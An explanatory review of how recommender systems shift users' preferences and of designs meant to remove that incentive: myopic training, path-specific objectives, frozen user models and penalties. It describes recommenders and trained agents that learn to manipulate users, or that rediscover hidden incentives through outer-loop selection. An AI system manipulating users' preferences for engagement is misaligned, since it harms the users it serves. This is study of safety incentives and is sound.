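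The measure scores a user's interest in a category during each period by adding up their ratings, weighted by how well each book fits the category. Scores within two standard deviations of the user's recent average count as normal. When a user's score goes from above this range to below it, the barrier is the sum of the scores in between. If Maria's cookbook scores run 12, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and only the 12 and the 1 fall outside her normal range, her barrier is 7 + 6 + 5 = 18. A recommender that kept drawing her back to cookbooks might lengthen the middle stretch and raise her barrier.

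After adjusting for how many ratings people made in each period, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the two decades. The growth is statistically very clear, but Amazon's recommender may not have caused it, because the study has no comparison group of customers without the recommender and much else about Amazon changed in those years. The barrier is a sum of ratings, so it would also rise if readers became more generous or if sellers listed books under more closely related categories. Rystrøm concedes that the study offers no "smoking gun", since ratings are only a small part of what the recommender learns from and the early years contain few observations.

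The sample is also very selective. The measure exists only for people who rated many books and then visibly left a category, which is 50,626 of some 15 million users, or about 0.3% (the paper reports 0.1%, apparently from dividing by the number of ratings). Someone whom the recommender had kept in cookbooks for good would not appear in the data. A more convincing study would need Amazon to have changed its recommender for some customers while leaving it unchanged for others.

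Even when researchers can measure narrowing well, it is hard to attribute to a recommender. Rystrøm describes an earlier analysis by Nguyen and colleagues, who found that MovieLens users saw slightly less diverse films over time, but that the decline was smaller among users who followed the recommendations than among those who didn't.

### What a short experiment can rule out

Studies of stated attitudes, like the two experiments on opposing political posts described earlier, give mixed results. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* cites a large-scale experiment by Guess and colleagues (2023) that found no short-term filter-bubble effect on political attitudes, and an observational study that found recommendations leading people toward more extreme content. The second finding is about the content people see, so it doesn't contradict the first, which is about their attitudes.

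How reassuring a null result is depends on how people change. Suppose that each day a feed moves people a fixed fraction of the remaining distance between their attitudes and its content, and that a 90-day experiment finds no effect and rules out a shift of more than 5% of that distance. At the fastest rate that fits this result, people could cover about 64% of the distance in five years, because five years is about 20 periods of 90 days and 0.95^20 is about 0.36. But if people also return 1% of the way toward their original attitudes each day, the same result limits the shift to about 8%, however long they use the app. The experiment can't be used to distinguish these cases, since both predict almost no change in 90 days.

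Participants in experiments on established platforms have often used the old feed for years. If its effects last, switching it off for three months would change little, even if the feed changed those people a great deal when they joined. Randomizing newcomers would avoid this problem. The average change can also be near zero because people moved in opposite directions, so researchers need to measure the spread of attitudes as well.

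User tampering can increase total clicks within a single session only if users change quickly, so null results from short experiments are still useful evidence about it. If three months of a feed barely move people's attitudes, a few posts probably can't move them enough to make up for the lost clicks. Preferences for videos might change much faster than attitudes, but these results make fast political tampering less plausible.

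Comparing users at a single moment can also get the direction of a recommender's effect wrong. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* simulates users fitted to Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records. At the end of a run, users who followed recommendations more often could appear to have more varied consumption, but each individual's variety fell over time with every recommender in the study. Some of that narrowing may come from habits built into the simulated users, because 40% of the items they consider when choosing independently come from their own past favorites. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how snapshots mislead than of how much real tastes narrow.

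### Three rules from psychology

Whether slow drift levels off, continues or reverses depends on human psychology. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues turn three classic psychological findings into rules for how preferences change. In these rules, u_t is the user's preferences, x_t is the item shown, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of change.

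*Mere exposure* is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. Each item pulls preferences a fixed fraction of the way toward itself:

u_{t+1} − u_t = γ (x_t − u_t)

*Operant conditioning* is the tendency to repeat what turned out well and avoid what turned out badly. The formula compares the user's rating of an item with a weighted average of their past ratings, and calls the difference k_t the surprise:

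u_{t+1} − u_t = γ |k_t| (± x_t − u_t)

The sign is plus for a pleasant surprise, which moves preferences toward the item, and minus for a disappointment, which moves them toward its opposite. (The paper's printed formula for surprise subtracts the new rating from the expected one, which reverses this. The example below follows the paper's description.)

*Hedonic adaptation* is the tendency for changes in happiness to fade. Preferences return toward a fixed baseline b, whatever the app shows:

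u_{t+1} − u_t = γ (b − u_t)

To compare the rules, suppose Sam's preferences for politics and sport are (0.4, 0.6) and the app shows ten sport videos in a row. Let γ be 0.1, ignore random noise, and let each new rating make up half of Sam's next expectation. Sam's liking for sport then changes as follows:

| Rule | Liking for sport at the start | After ten sport videos |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | 0.60 | 0.86 |
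| Operant conditioning, if Sam expected videos worth 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Operant conditioning, if Sam expected videos worth 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Hedonic adaptation, with a baseline of 0.2 for sport | 0.60 | 0.34 |

Depending on the row, the same feed raises Sam's liking for sport, hardly affects it or appears to lower it. In the two rows for operant conditioning, a disappointment moves Sam's liking about four times as far as a pleasant surprise of the same size, because a liking of 0.6 is much closer to full enthusiasm at 1 than to its opposite at −1. Curmei and colleagues noticed this asymmetry and doubt that real users show it.

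In longer simulations, the rules also predict different patterns. With mere exposure, a recommender that always shows the item with the highest predicted rating draws the user's preferences to that one item. With operant conditioning, the same recommender produces cycles of booms and crashes. The user enjoys a run of similar items and comes to expect that much enjoyment, and then a small disappointment sets off a decline until they are bored with everything. Curmei and colleagues found no such cycles in the psychological literature, which may mean that their formula is wrong or that psychologists haven't studied anything quite like a recommender.

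The safe shifts that Carroll and colleagues propose depend on which model of preference change is right. If mere exposure is right, random slates pull people's preferences toward the average of everything on the platform, and in the simulations this leaves users with only weak preferences. The natural preference shift would then be toward near-indifference, and it is hard to see why a recommender should preserve that. If hedonic adaptation alone is at work, every policy produces the same shift, so the distance from the natural shift is always zero and the penalty has no effect.

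### How well the evidence supports each rule

Mere exposure has the most research behind it, including a review of 200 studies, but many of these used meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who couldn't read them. In the experiment closest to recommendation, people saw fictional products of different proportions. Each extra showing raised the rating of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. Most of the evidence for operant conditioning comes from animals, and applying it to tastes also requires assuming that a change in behaviour reflects a change in preference.

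For hedonic adaptation, Curmei and colleagues cite experiments in which people's liking for a painting fell by about 12 points out of 100 over three 15-second viewings, and their liking for a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and a minute in. The formula fits these experiments poorly because they show people tiring of one particular thing, while the formula moves all of a person's preferences toward a baseline regardless of what they have just seen. Together with the product experiment, they also suggest that repetition can raise or lower liking depending on the material and the timing.

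Curmei and colleagues didn't test any of the rules on platform data, and they explicitly don't claim that the rules would fit such data well. But a platform could check the rules' predictions. Mere exposure predicts that a user's ratings stay fairly steady while the content changes, and operant conditioning predicts that ratings swing up and down. An experiment with randomly assigned breaks from the app could test hedonic adaptation. If Sam's tastes return toward their old position during a break, something other than the feed is changing them. Under mere exposure alone, they would stay as they were when the break began.

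The paper also uses psychology to criticize other models. In one, the system's estimate of a person's preferences enters directly into the equation for those preferences, and the conclusion that users become more extreme rests on a proof that the estimates diverge. Suppose the app wrongly estimates that Sam loves sport but never shows him any. The model would still predict that his preferences move toward sport, although he never sees the estimate. An estimate can change Sam only through the slates that the app chooses because of it, so a proof that estimates diverge doesn't show that people's preferences do. Curmei and colleagues reject another model because it predicts that repeated recommendations make interest in a topic grow without limit.

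They also object that the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues doesn't discuss whether people use recommenders the way its simulated users do, choosing preferences that suit what they expect to see. Dylan Hadfield-Menell is an author of both papers. The objection is weaker because the estimator is meant to learn from logs how people change, but all its reported successes come from simulated users who follow that one rule. Nobody has shown that it would recover the boom-and-crash pattern of operant conditioning, and logs only ten steps long might capture the rise without the crash.

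If preferences do change with exposure, a recommender built to shift them can raise both engagement and variety, the usual measures of a healthy platform, and a manager watching those measures would not see the shift. Curmei and colleagues built a recommender that shows only items lying in the direction in which its estimate of the user last moved. For users with fixed tastes, it does worse than a standard recommender that balances engagement against variety. For users who come to like what they are shown (the mere-exposure effect), it does better on both, because it keeps pushing them through new tastes.

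### Users who ignore recommendations on purpose

All these rules treat the user as passive. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) summarizes a well-known model by Rossi and colleagues in which one user repeatedly sees articles from two opposite extremes. The recommendations make the user's opinion more extreme, which increases engagement. The user can decline to click, but the recommended article influences them anyway.

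*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) instead lets an unclicked recommendation have no direct effect. Without the influence of friends, and with u_t now standing for a single opinion between −1 and 1, its rule is

after a click: x_t pulls on the opinion, so u_{t+1} = α u_0 + β u_t + (1 − α − β) x_t

without a click: u_{t+1} = (α u_0 + β u_t) / (α + β)

Here u_0 is the person's innate opinion, and the weights α and β are constants (this β is unrelated to the one in the choice rule). Reactive users start with some probability of clicking and divide it by a fixed number each time their opinion has drifted past a tolerance. The paper cites surveys in which people report choosing their clicks strategically, though surveys don't show how accurately people judge their own drift.

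Suppose Sam's innate opinion is 0 and both weights are 0.4. His old app recommended content at 0.5, and because he clicked everything, his opinion settled at about 0.17. This never exceeded his tolerance of 0.25, so he never cut back, and he looks passive in the logs. The company now wants to forecast the effect of recommending content at 1. A model that had learned the rule for clicks perfectly would predict that Sam keeps clicking and settles at 0.33. But two clicks in a row move his opinion from 0 to 0.28, past his tolerance, so he halves his clicking, and he halves it again each time this happens. In the long run he hardly clicks at all and his opinion returns toward 0. The forecast therefore overstates both the shift and the engagement, which makes the safety check more cautious but the business case too optimistic.

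Estimates of past shifts can also come out backwards. Suppose Sam used to click 90% of the political posts he saw and has cut back to 45% because he noticed his views hardening. Under the logit rule with β = 1 and an equally available option to click nothing, the estimated value of a political post falls from 2.2 to −0.2. Sam therefore appears to have lost interest in politics, although he cut back to resist a change in his views. The estimate is correct under the narrow definition of a preference, but it hides the drift that a designer would want to know about. The network might learn to predict such cutbacks if the logs contain many of them, but the fixed choice rule would still make them look like a loss of interest.

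The reverse mistake is more dangerous. If most people in the logs protect themselves by skipping content, a model that treats every slate as having its full effect will estimate that slates change people only slightly. It would then underestimate the effect of the same slates on a newcomer, or a thirteen-year-old, who clicks on everything.

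## Removing the incentive instead of penalizing the shift

Penalizing preference shifts requires a model of how people change and a reliable baseline, and designers may have neither. Another approach is to build a recommender that isn't rewarded for changing its users' preferences, so designers don't have to decide which changes are bad.

The best argument for removing the incentive concerns changes that the recommender didn't cause. Suppose Maria's preferences for cooking and running were (3, 1) in January. A friend then talks her into running a marathon, and by June they are (1, 3). A recommender penalized for distance from her initial preferences, with equal weights, scores each pick by its value to Maria now plus its value to her in January. A marathon diary scores 3 + 1 = 4. If the recommender could restore her January preferences, each recipe would score 3 + 3 = 6. The penalty therefore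 gives a long-horizon recommender an incentive to undo a change it didn't cause. Adding the natural shift as a second baseline wouldn't help unless the user model could predict the friend's influence. A recommender with no incentive to change her preferences would show her the diaries.

In a footnote, Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They think having no incentive is often better, because people also change in response to good arguments and evidence.

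### Counting only the next click

The simplest way to remove the incentive to change users is myopic training, which gives later clicks a weight of zero. Tonight's slate can change only Maria's later preferences, so the recommender can't increase its reward by changing her, and its designers don't need to know how she changes.

Methods that remove the incentive also ignore later effects that everyone would want to count, such as a user skipping a later visit to the app because a video was oversold. The incentive also stays removed only if no other part of the process rewards later engagement.

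### How an outer loop brings the incentive back

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* when a behaviour would raise a system's performance, and *hidden* when the system wouldn't learn that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited data and capacity. Myopic training hides the incentive to change users without removing it, so changing the training method can reveal it again.

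To test when this happens, they built a small game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more immediately but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects therefore earns −½ per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperating is the unwanted behaviour because it gives up reward now to improve conditions later, as a recommender does when it shows someone an annoying post to harden their views. An agent trained with a discount factor of 0 should defect.

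Agents trained by a standard algorithm to maximize only their immediate reward almost always defected. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts every learner's training settings. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often cooperated, even though each agent's own training still counted only the immediate reward. The outer loop compares agents by their reward at the end of an interval, when a habitual cooperator is earning 0 and a habitual defector −½, so it copies the cooperators.

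Agents cooperated even when the interval was a single step, which gave the outer loop a horizon no longer than theirs. Krueger and colleagues think that the outer loop then exploits a correlation, since an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated a moment ago and is now benefiting from it. They found a similar effect with no outer loop at all. Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a starting point that they had chosen to make this possible. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore does not completely rule out cooperation.

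The proposed remedy is *context swapping*. Each learner moves to a different copy of the environment at every step, so whatever it sacrifices in one copy benefits the next learner to arrive there. In the game, this reduced cooperation nearly to the level seen without an outer loop, except in small populations with short intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The second test environment was a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article a user would click, and the site put that article at the top. Seeing an article always made that type of user a little more interested in its topic. Users who got articles they liked also became more loyal and visited more often. The site could therefore cause both kinds of *auto-induced distributional shift*, changes in users' preferences and changes in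 the mix of users.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with populations of 20 recommenders, with and without an outer loop that selected the most accurate ones every ten steps. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. One type of user typically took over the site within a few hundred steps. Better predictions alone don't explain the extra drift. Among equally accurate recommenders, those with the outer loop caused more shift above 60% accuracy and less below it. The researchers had built the drift into the environment, so the experiment shows only that an outer loop can increase it. The results also depended on loyalty changing faster than interests.

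Context swapping didn't work on the news site. The copies of the site began with identical users but diverged, so the best recommendations in one could be wrong in another, and swapping mostly slowed learning.

On a real platform, the outer loop may be the company's practice of keeping the versions of a recommender that do best. Engineers could imitate context swapping by randomly reassigning users to a different version each day, so that no version got credit for how it had changed people the day before. But companies like Kuaishou compare versions to find out which one makes people want to come back, and they couldn't tell if users switched versions every day.

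### Leaving out reward that passes through preferences

Myopic training discards every later effect, but *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes discarding only those that work by changing the user. The paper calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Examples are someone's political beliefs and the price of a share, which the law may forbid a trading program to move on purpose. Everything else is *robust* state, which the system may influence freely. For Maria's app, her preferences could be delicate and the number of her visits robust.

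The recommender chooses each slate as follows:

1. The designer picks a default, such as a trusted policy, and estimates the course that Maria's preferences would take under it from now on.
2. For each slate the recommender might show, a simulation works out her later visits and clicks while holding her preferences to that default course.
3. The recommender shows the slate with the highest simulated total.
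4. At the next step, the calculation starts again from Maria's actual preferences, whatever they have become.

In the earlier detour example, Maria clicks 40% of matching political posts and 10% of opposing ones, and seeing one opposing post raises her click rate on matching posts to 44%. Over 20 later steps, an ordinary long-horizon recommender expects 0.10 + 20 × 0.44 = 8.9 clicks if it starts with the opposing post and 0.40 + 20 × 0.40 = 8.4 if it starts with a matching one, so it shows the opposing post first. If the simulation keeps her preferences fixed, starting with the opposing post leads to only 0.10 + 20 × 0.40 = 8.1 clicks, so the recommender starts with a matching post. It still avoids the oversold video, because a missed visit is part of the robust state.

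That advantage over myopic training depends on which variables the designer treats as delicate. If Maria's trust in the app counted as delicate, the recommender would lose its incentive not to cheat her. Farquhar and colleagues describe this choice as a complicated ethical decision and acknowledge that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into separate variables.

They suggest three ways to estimate the default course. The most principled is to simulate a trusted policy, which requires a model of how slates change preferences. A designer without one can assume a rule for how preferences usually develop, or hold them at a fixed value. Beyond a single step, the required total has to come from a simulation or further assumptions. No experiment on real users can measure it, because Maria's preferences can't both change and not change.

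However, the default removes the incentive as long as it is independent of the slate under consideration, even if it is inaccurate. Suppose the designer uses a random feed as the default, and random feeds harden people's views. The simulation then treats Maria as clicking 44% of matching posts whatever the app shows her, so an opposing post still loses clicks now and gains none later. The same mistake is worse with the penalty, because the penalty then uses the harmful shift as its standard for what is safe.

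Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can barge them into a river. An ordinary agent barges and gets 10. With the path-specific objective, the simulation keeps the person on the path, so the short path appears worthless and the agent takes the long one for a reward of 1. If the agents are then scored with a penalty of 11 for barging, the ordinary agent gets −1 and the path-specific agent gets 1, even though the path-specific agent's objective did not include the penalty.

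They then made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes barged the person by accident. Once the person was in the river, the agent took the short path. Similarly, if a friend gets Maria interested in running, the recommender will serve her new interest. It will do the same if it changed her interests by accident, and it has no reason to change them back.

They also tested the method on the news site from Krueger and colleagues, with interests as the delicate state and loyalty as the robust one. The outer loop now selected recommenders by how accurate they would have been if users' interests had followed the default course. Across 100 runs, all three ways of estimating that course slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, with simulating a trusted policy slightly ahead. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer.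 In the same comparison, context swapping reduced drift at first but later increased it, because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate.

The drift slowed but didn't stop, and even a completely random recommender caused some drift. In this environment, users become more interested in whatever they see, and an accurate recommender repeatedly shows them the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but stays closed under random fumbling. Whether people's tastes are stable in this sense is an empirical question, and proving stability is much harder than finding a counterexample.

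### Rewarding clicks from an earlier version of the user

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) and *Agent Incentives* describe a simpler design. The designer trains a model of Maria's preferences, freezes it, and rewards the recommender for the clicks the model predicts instead of the clicks she makes. If the recommender changes Maria's real preferences, its reward stays the same. It is still rewarded for showing her things she likes, because the frozen model predicts clicks on them. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a special case of their method in which the delicate state stays at a fixed value.

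The design needs a good model of what Maria likes at one moment, but no model of how she changes. Evans and Kasirzadeh object that the frozen model goes out of date. In their example, a user becomes interested in politics on their own and clicks on the few political items they see, but the system doesn't start recommending more. A recommender that still followed Maria's January model in June would show her recipes instead of marathon diaries and give her a third of the value she could have had. To fix this, the designer would have to simulate how her tastes develop on their own, and the simulation could not depend on what she does on the app. Evans and Kasirzadeh credit Carroll and colleagues with some progress on this problem but think it needs much more work.

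One compromise is to refresh the model, perhaps once a month, though the refreshed model learns from clicks that the recommender has influenced. If training counts reward from after a refresh, the recommender can again gain by changing Maria, because the next model will reflect the change. Leaving out that later reward removes this incentive from training, but the company's own tests can still reintroduce it.

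The frozen model can also contain the influence it is supposed to exclude. *Agent Incentives* warns that the model must predict whether the original user would click, without the effect of posts they have read since. Suppose the model reads Maria's recent history and has learned from logs that people who have just seen an opposing post click 44% of matching posts. A recommender rewarded for predicted clicks would then learn to show her an opposing post first, just as one rewarded for real clicks would. The paper suggests training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the app offered it individually.

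*Discovering Agents* (2022) shows that the standard causal diagram can hide an incentive to change the user. The diagram has no path from the recommendation through Maria's changed opinion to the reward, so it seems to rule out any such incentive. But if the designers trained the click model on past data, the reward rule depends on how people react to content. Different reactions would have produced a different click model, and so a different policy. The same diagram can therefore describe both a safe system and an unsafe one. According to the paper, such diagrams are reliable only if no part of the system, apart from the decisions, adapts to how the other parts work.

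### Large shifts without any incentive

In the earlier mere-exposure example, Sam's preferences for politics and sport start at (0.4, 0.6) and move a tenth of the way toward each item he sees. A recommender rewarded by a frozen model of Sam shows him sport every time, because sport scores 0.6 in the model and politics scores 0.4. After 30 videos, his preference for sport is 0.98 and his interest in politics has almost disappeared. This change didn't increase the recommender's reward, which stayed at 0.6 per video. A myopic recommender would also have shown him only sport.

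The penalty wouldn't have prevented it either, because all three ratings in the penalized objective favor showing Sam sport. Sport is also the more valuable item by his initial preferences, and by those he would have had with an even mix of random slates. The penalty discourages the recommender from leading people away from what they value under the baseline preferences, but it can let an existing taste crowd out the others. Kanwal and Tran's influence budget would register the change.

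In the 2022 experiment, the myopic recommender led users away from both baselines, and the penalty reduced unplanned drift as well as planned drift. Carroll and colleagues cite unplanned drift as an objection to the approaches of Krueger, Farquhar and their co-authors.

Resetting the reference point can also hide slow drift. If the app moves Maria's preferences by 3° a month and the designers update their model of her every month, the model is never off by more than 3°. After three years, her preferences have moved by 108°. The initial-preferences baseline would show the whole distance because it stays fixed.

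### An incentive that survives the penalty

A penalty leaves the gain from changing people in the reward and subtracts an amount meant to outweigh it. Whether that amount is large enough depends on estimates, and training can favor policies for which the estimates are wrong. In the earlier example, the penalized system left Bob alone because, with equal weights, showing conspiracy theories to the converted Bob scored −100 per step and doing nothing scored 30.

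Suppose the learned user model underestimates Bob's original dislike of the theories, putting it at −30 instead of −100. Showing theories to the converted Bob then appears to score 100 − 30 − 30 = 40. Converting him scores 120 points less than doing nothing at the first step and 10 points more at every later step, so over a long enough horizon the system converts him. Under a path-specific objective that holds Bob's preferences at their original value, the same mistaken model scores showing the theories at −30 and doing nothing at 10 at every step. The system therefore leaves him alone, and would do so unless the model were so wrong that the unconverted Bob seemed to like the theories.

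Reinforcement learning makes a model's errors more dangerous because it searches for the policy with the highest estimated total reward. The learned model in the 2022 paper made the recommenders that shifted users' preferences most look better than they were. Such an error would help a manipulative policy, although the penalized recommender trained on the model didn't noticeably exploit it. A path-specific recommender can also exploit errors in its simulation, for example by favoring a type of headline whose clicks the model overestimates, but those errors don't give it an incentive to change someone's preferences.

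### How the methods compare

| Method | Does it need a model of preference change? | Does it stop unplanned drift? | What does it cost in engagement? | What can a designer check before deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic training | No | No | All gains that depend on later clicks or visits | The discount factor, and whether any outer loop rewards later engagement |
| Path-specific objective | Only if the default course comes from a simulated policy | No, though it slowed drift in one simulation | Gains from changing users; accuracy hardly fell in that simulation | Whether the default course is independent of the recommender's actions |
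| Frozen user model | No, but it needs a good model of current preferences | No | Little at first, and more as tastes move on | How the designers trained the model, and when they refresh it |
| Penalty | Yes, for both the induced and the natural shift | Partly, if the baselines are good | About 30% in the 2022 simulation | The predicted shift, as far as the user model is accurate |

The losses in engagement come from different simulations, so they can't be ranked. Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site gave its recommenders little reason to sacrifice clicks, while in the 2022 simulation, shifting users greatly increased engagement. On a platform like the one simulated in 2022, a path-specific objective might also greatly reduce engagement, just as it left the earlier agent with 1 instead of 10.

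The last column matters most to a designer without a reliable user model. Someone can inspect a training setup without knowing how people change, whereas a forecast of preference shift is only as good as the model behind it. The designer can also run a training algorithm on the small game from Krueger and colleagues and see whether agents that are supposed to be myopic start to cooperate. An algorithm that fails this test would be a poor choice for a recommender, but passing is weaker evidence about a real platform because the game is so simple. Even a perfect inspection of the incentives wouldn't have revealed what happened to Sam, because finding that out takes a forecast or a trial with users.

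A designer could combine the two strategies. A path-specific objective would remove the reward for changing users, and a separate limit on the predicted shift would prevent some of the drift that remains. The limit would still need a user model, but the recommender would have less incentive to exploit that model's errors.

Later work has mostly modeled the drift directly. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyzes a user whose preferences change while an algorithm learns about them. It distinguishes this from the better-known problem of recommender bias, which can occur even if preferences never change, so correcting a biased algorithm doesn't by itself address preference shifts. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024, including researchers at Meta) addresses users' tendency to consume harmful content.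 It finds conditions under which a user's profile settles at a stable point, then chooses the policy that best balances clicks against harm there. In a film-recommendation simulation that started from real data, these policies did better than the alternatives on clicks and harm together.

Their method doesn't need a safe course for comparison, and because it evaluates the point where a profile settles, it accounts for unplanned drift. But someone has to decide which content is harmful, and the designer has to know the rule by which interests change. That may be manageable for content that a platform already bans or restricts, but Maria's move from recipes to marathons involves no harmful item to label.
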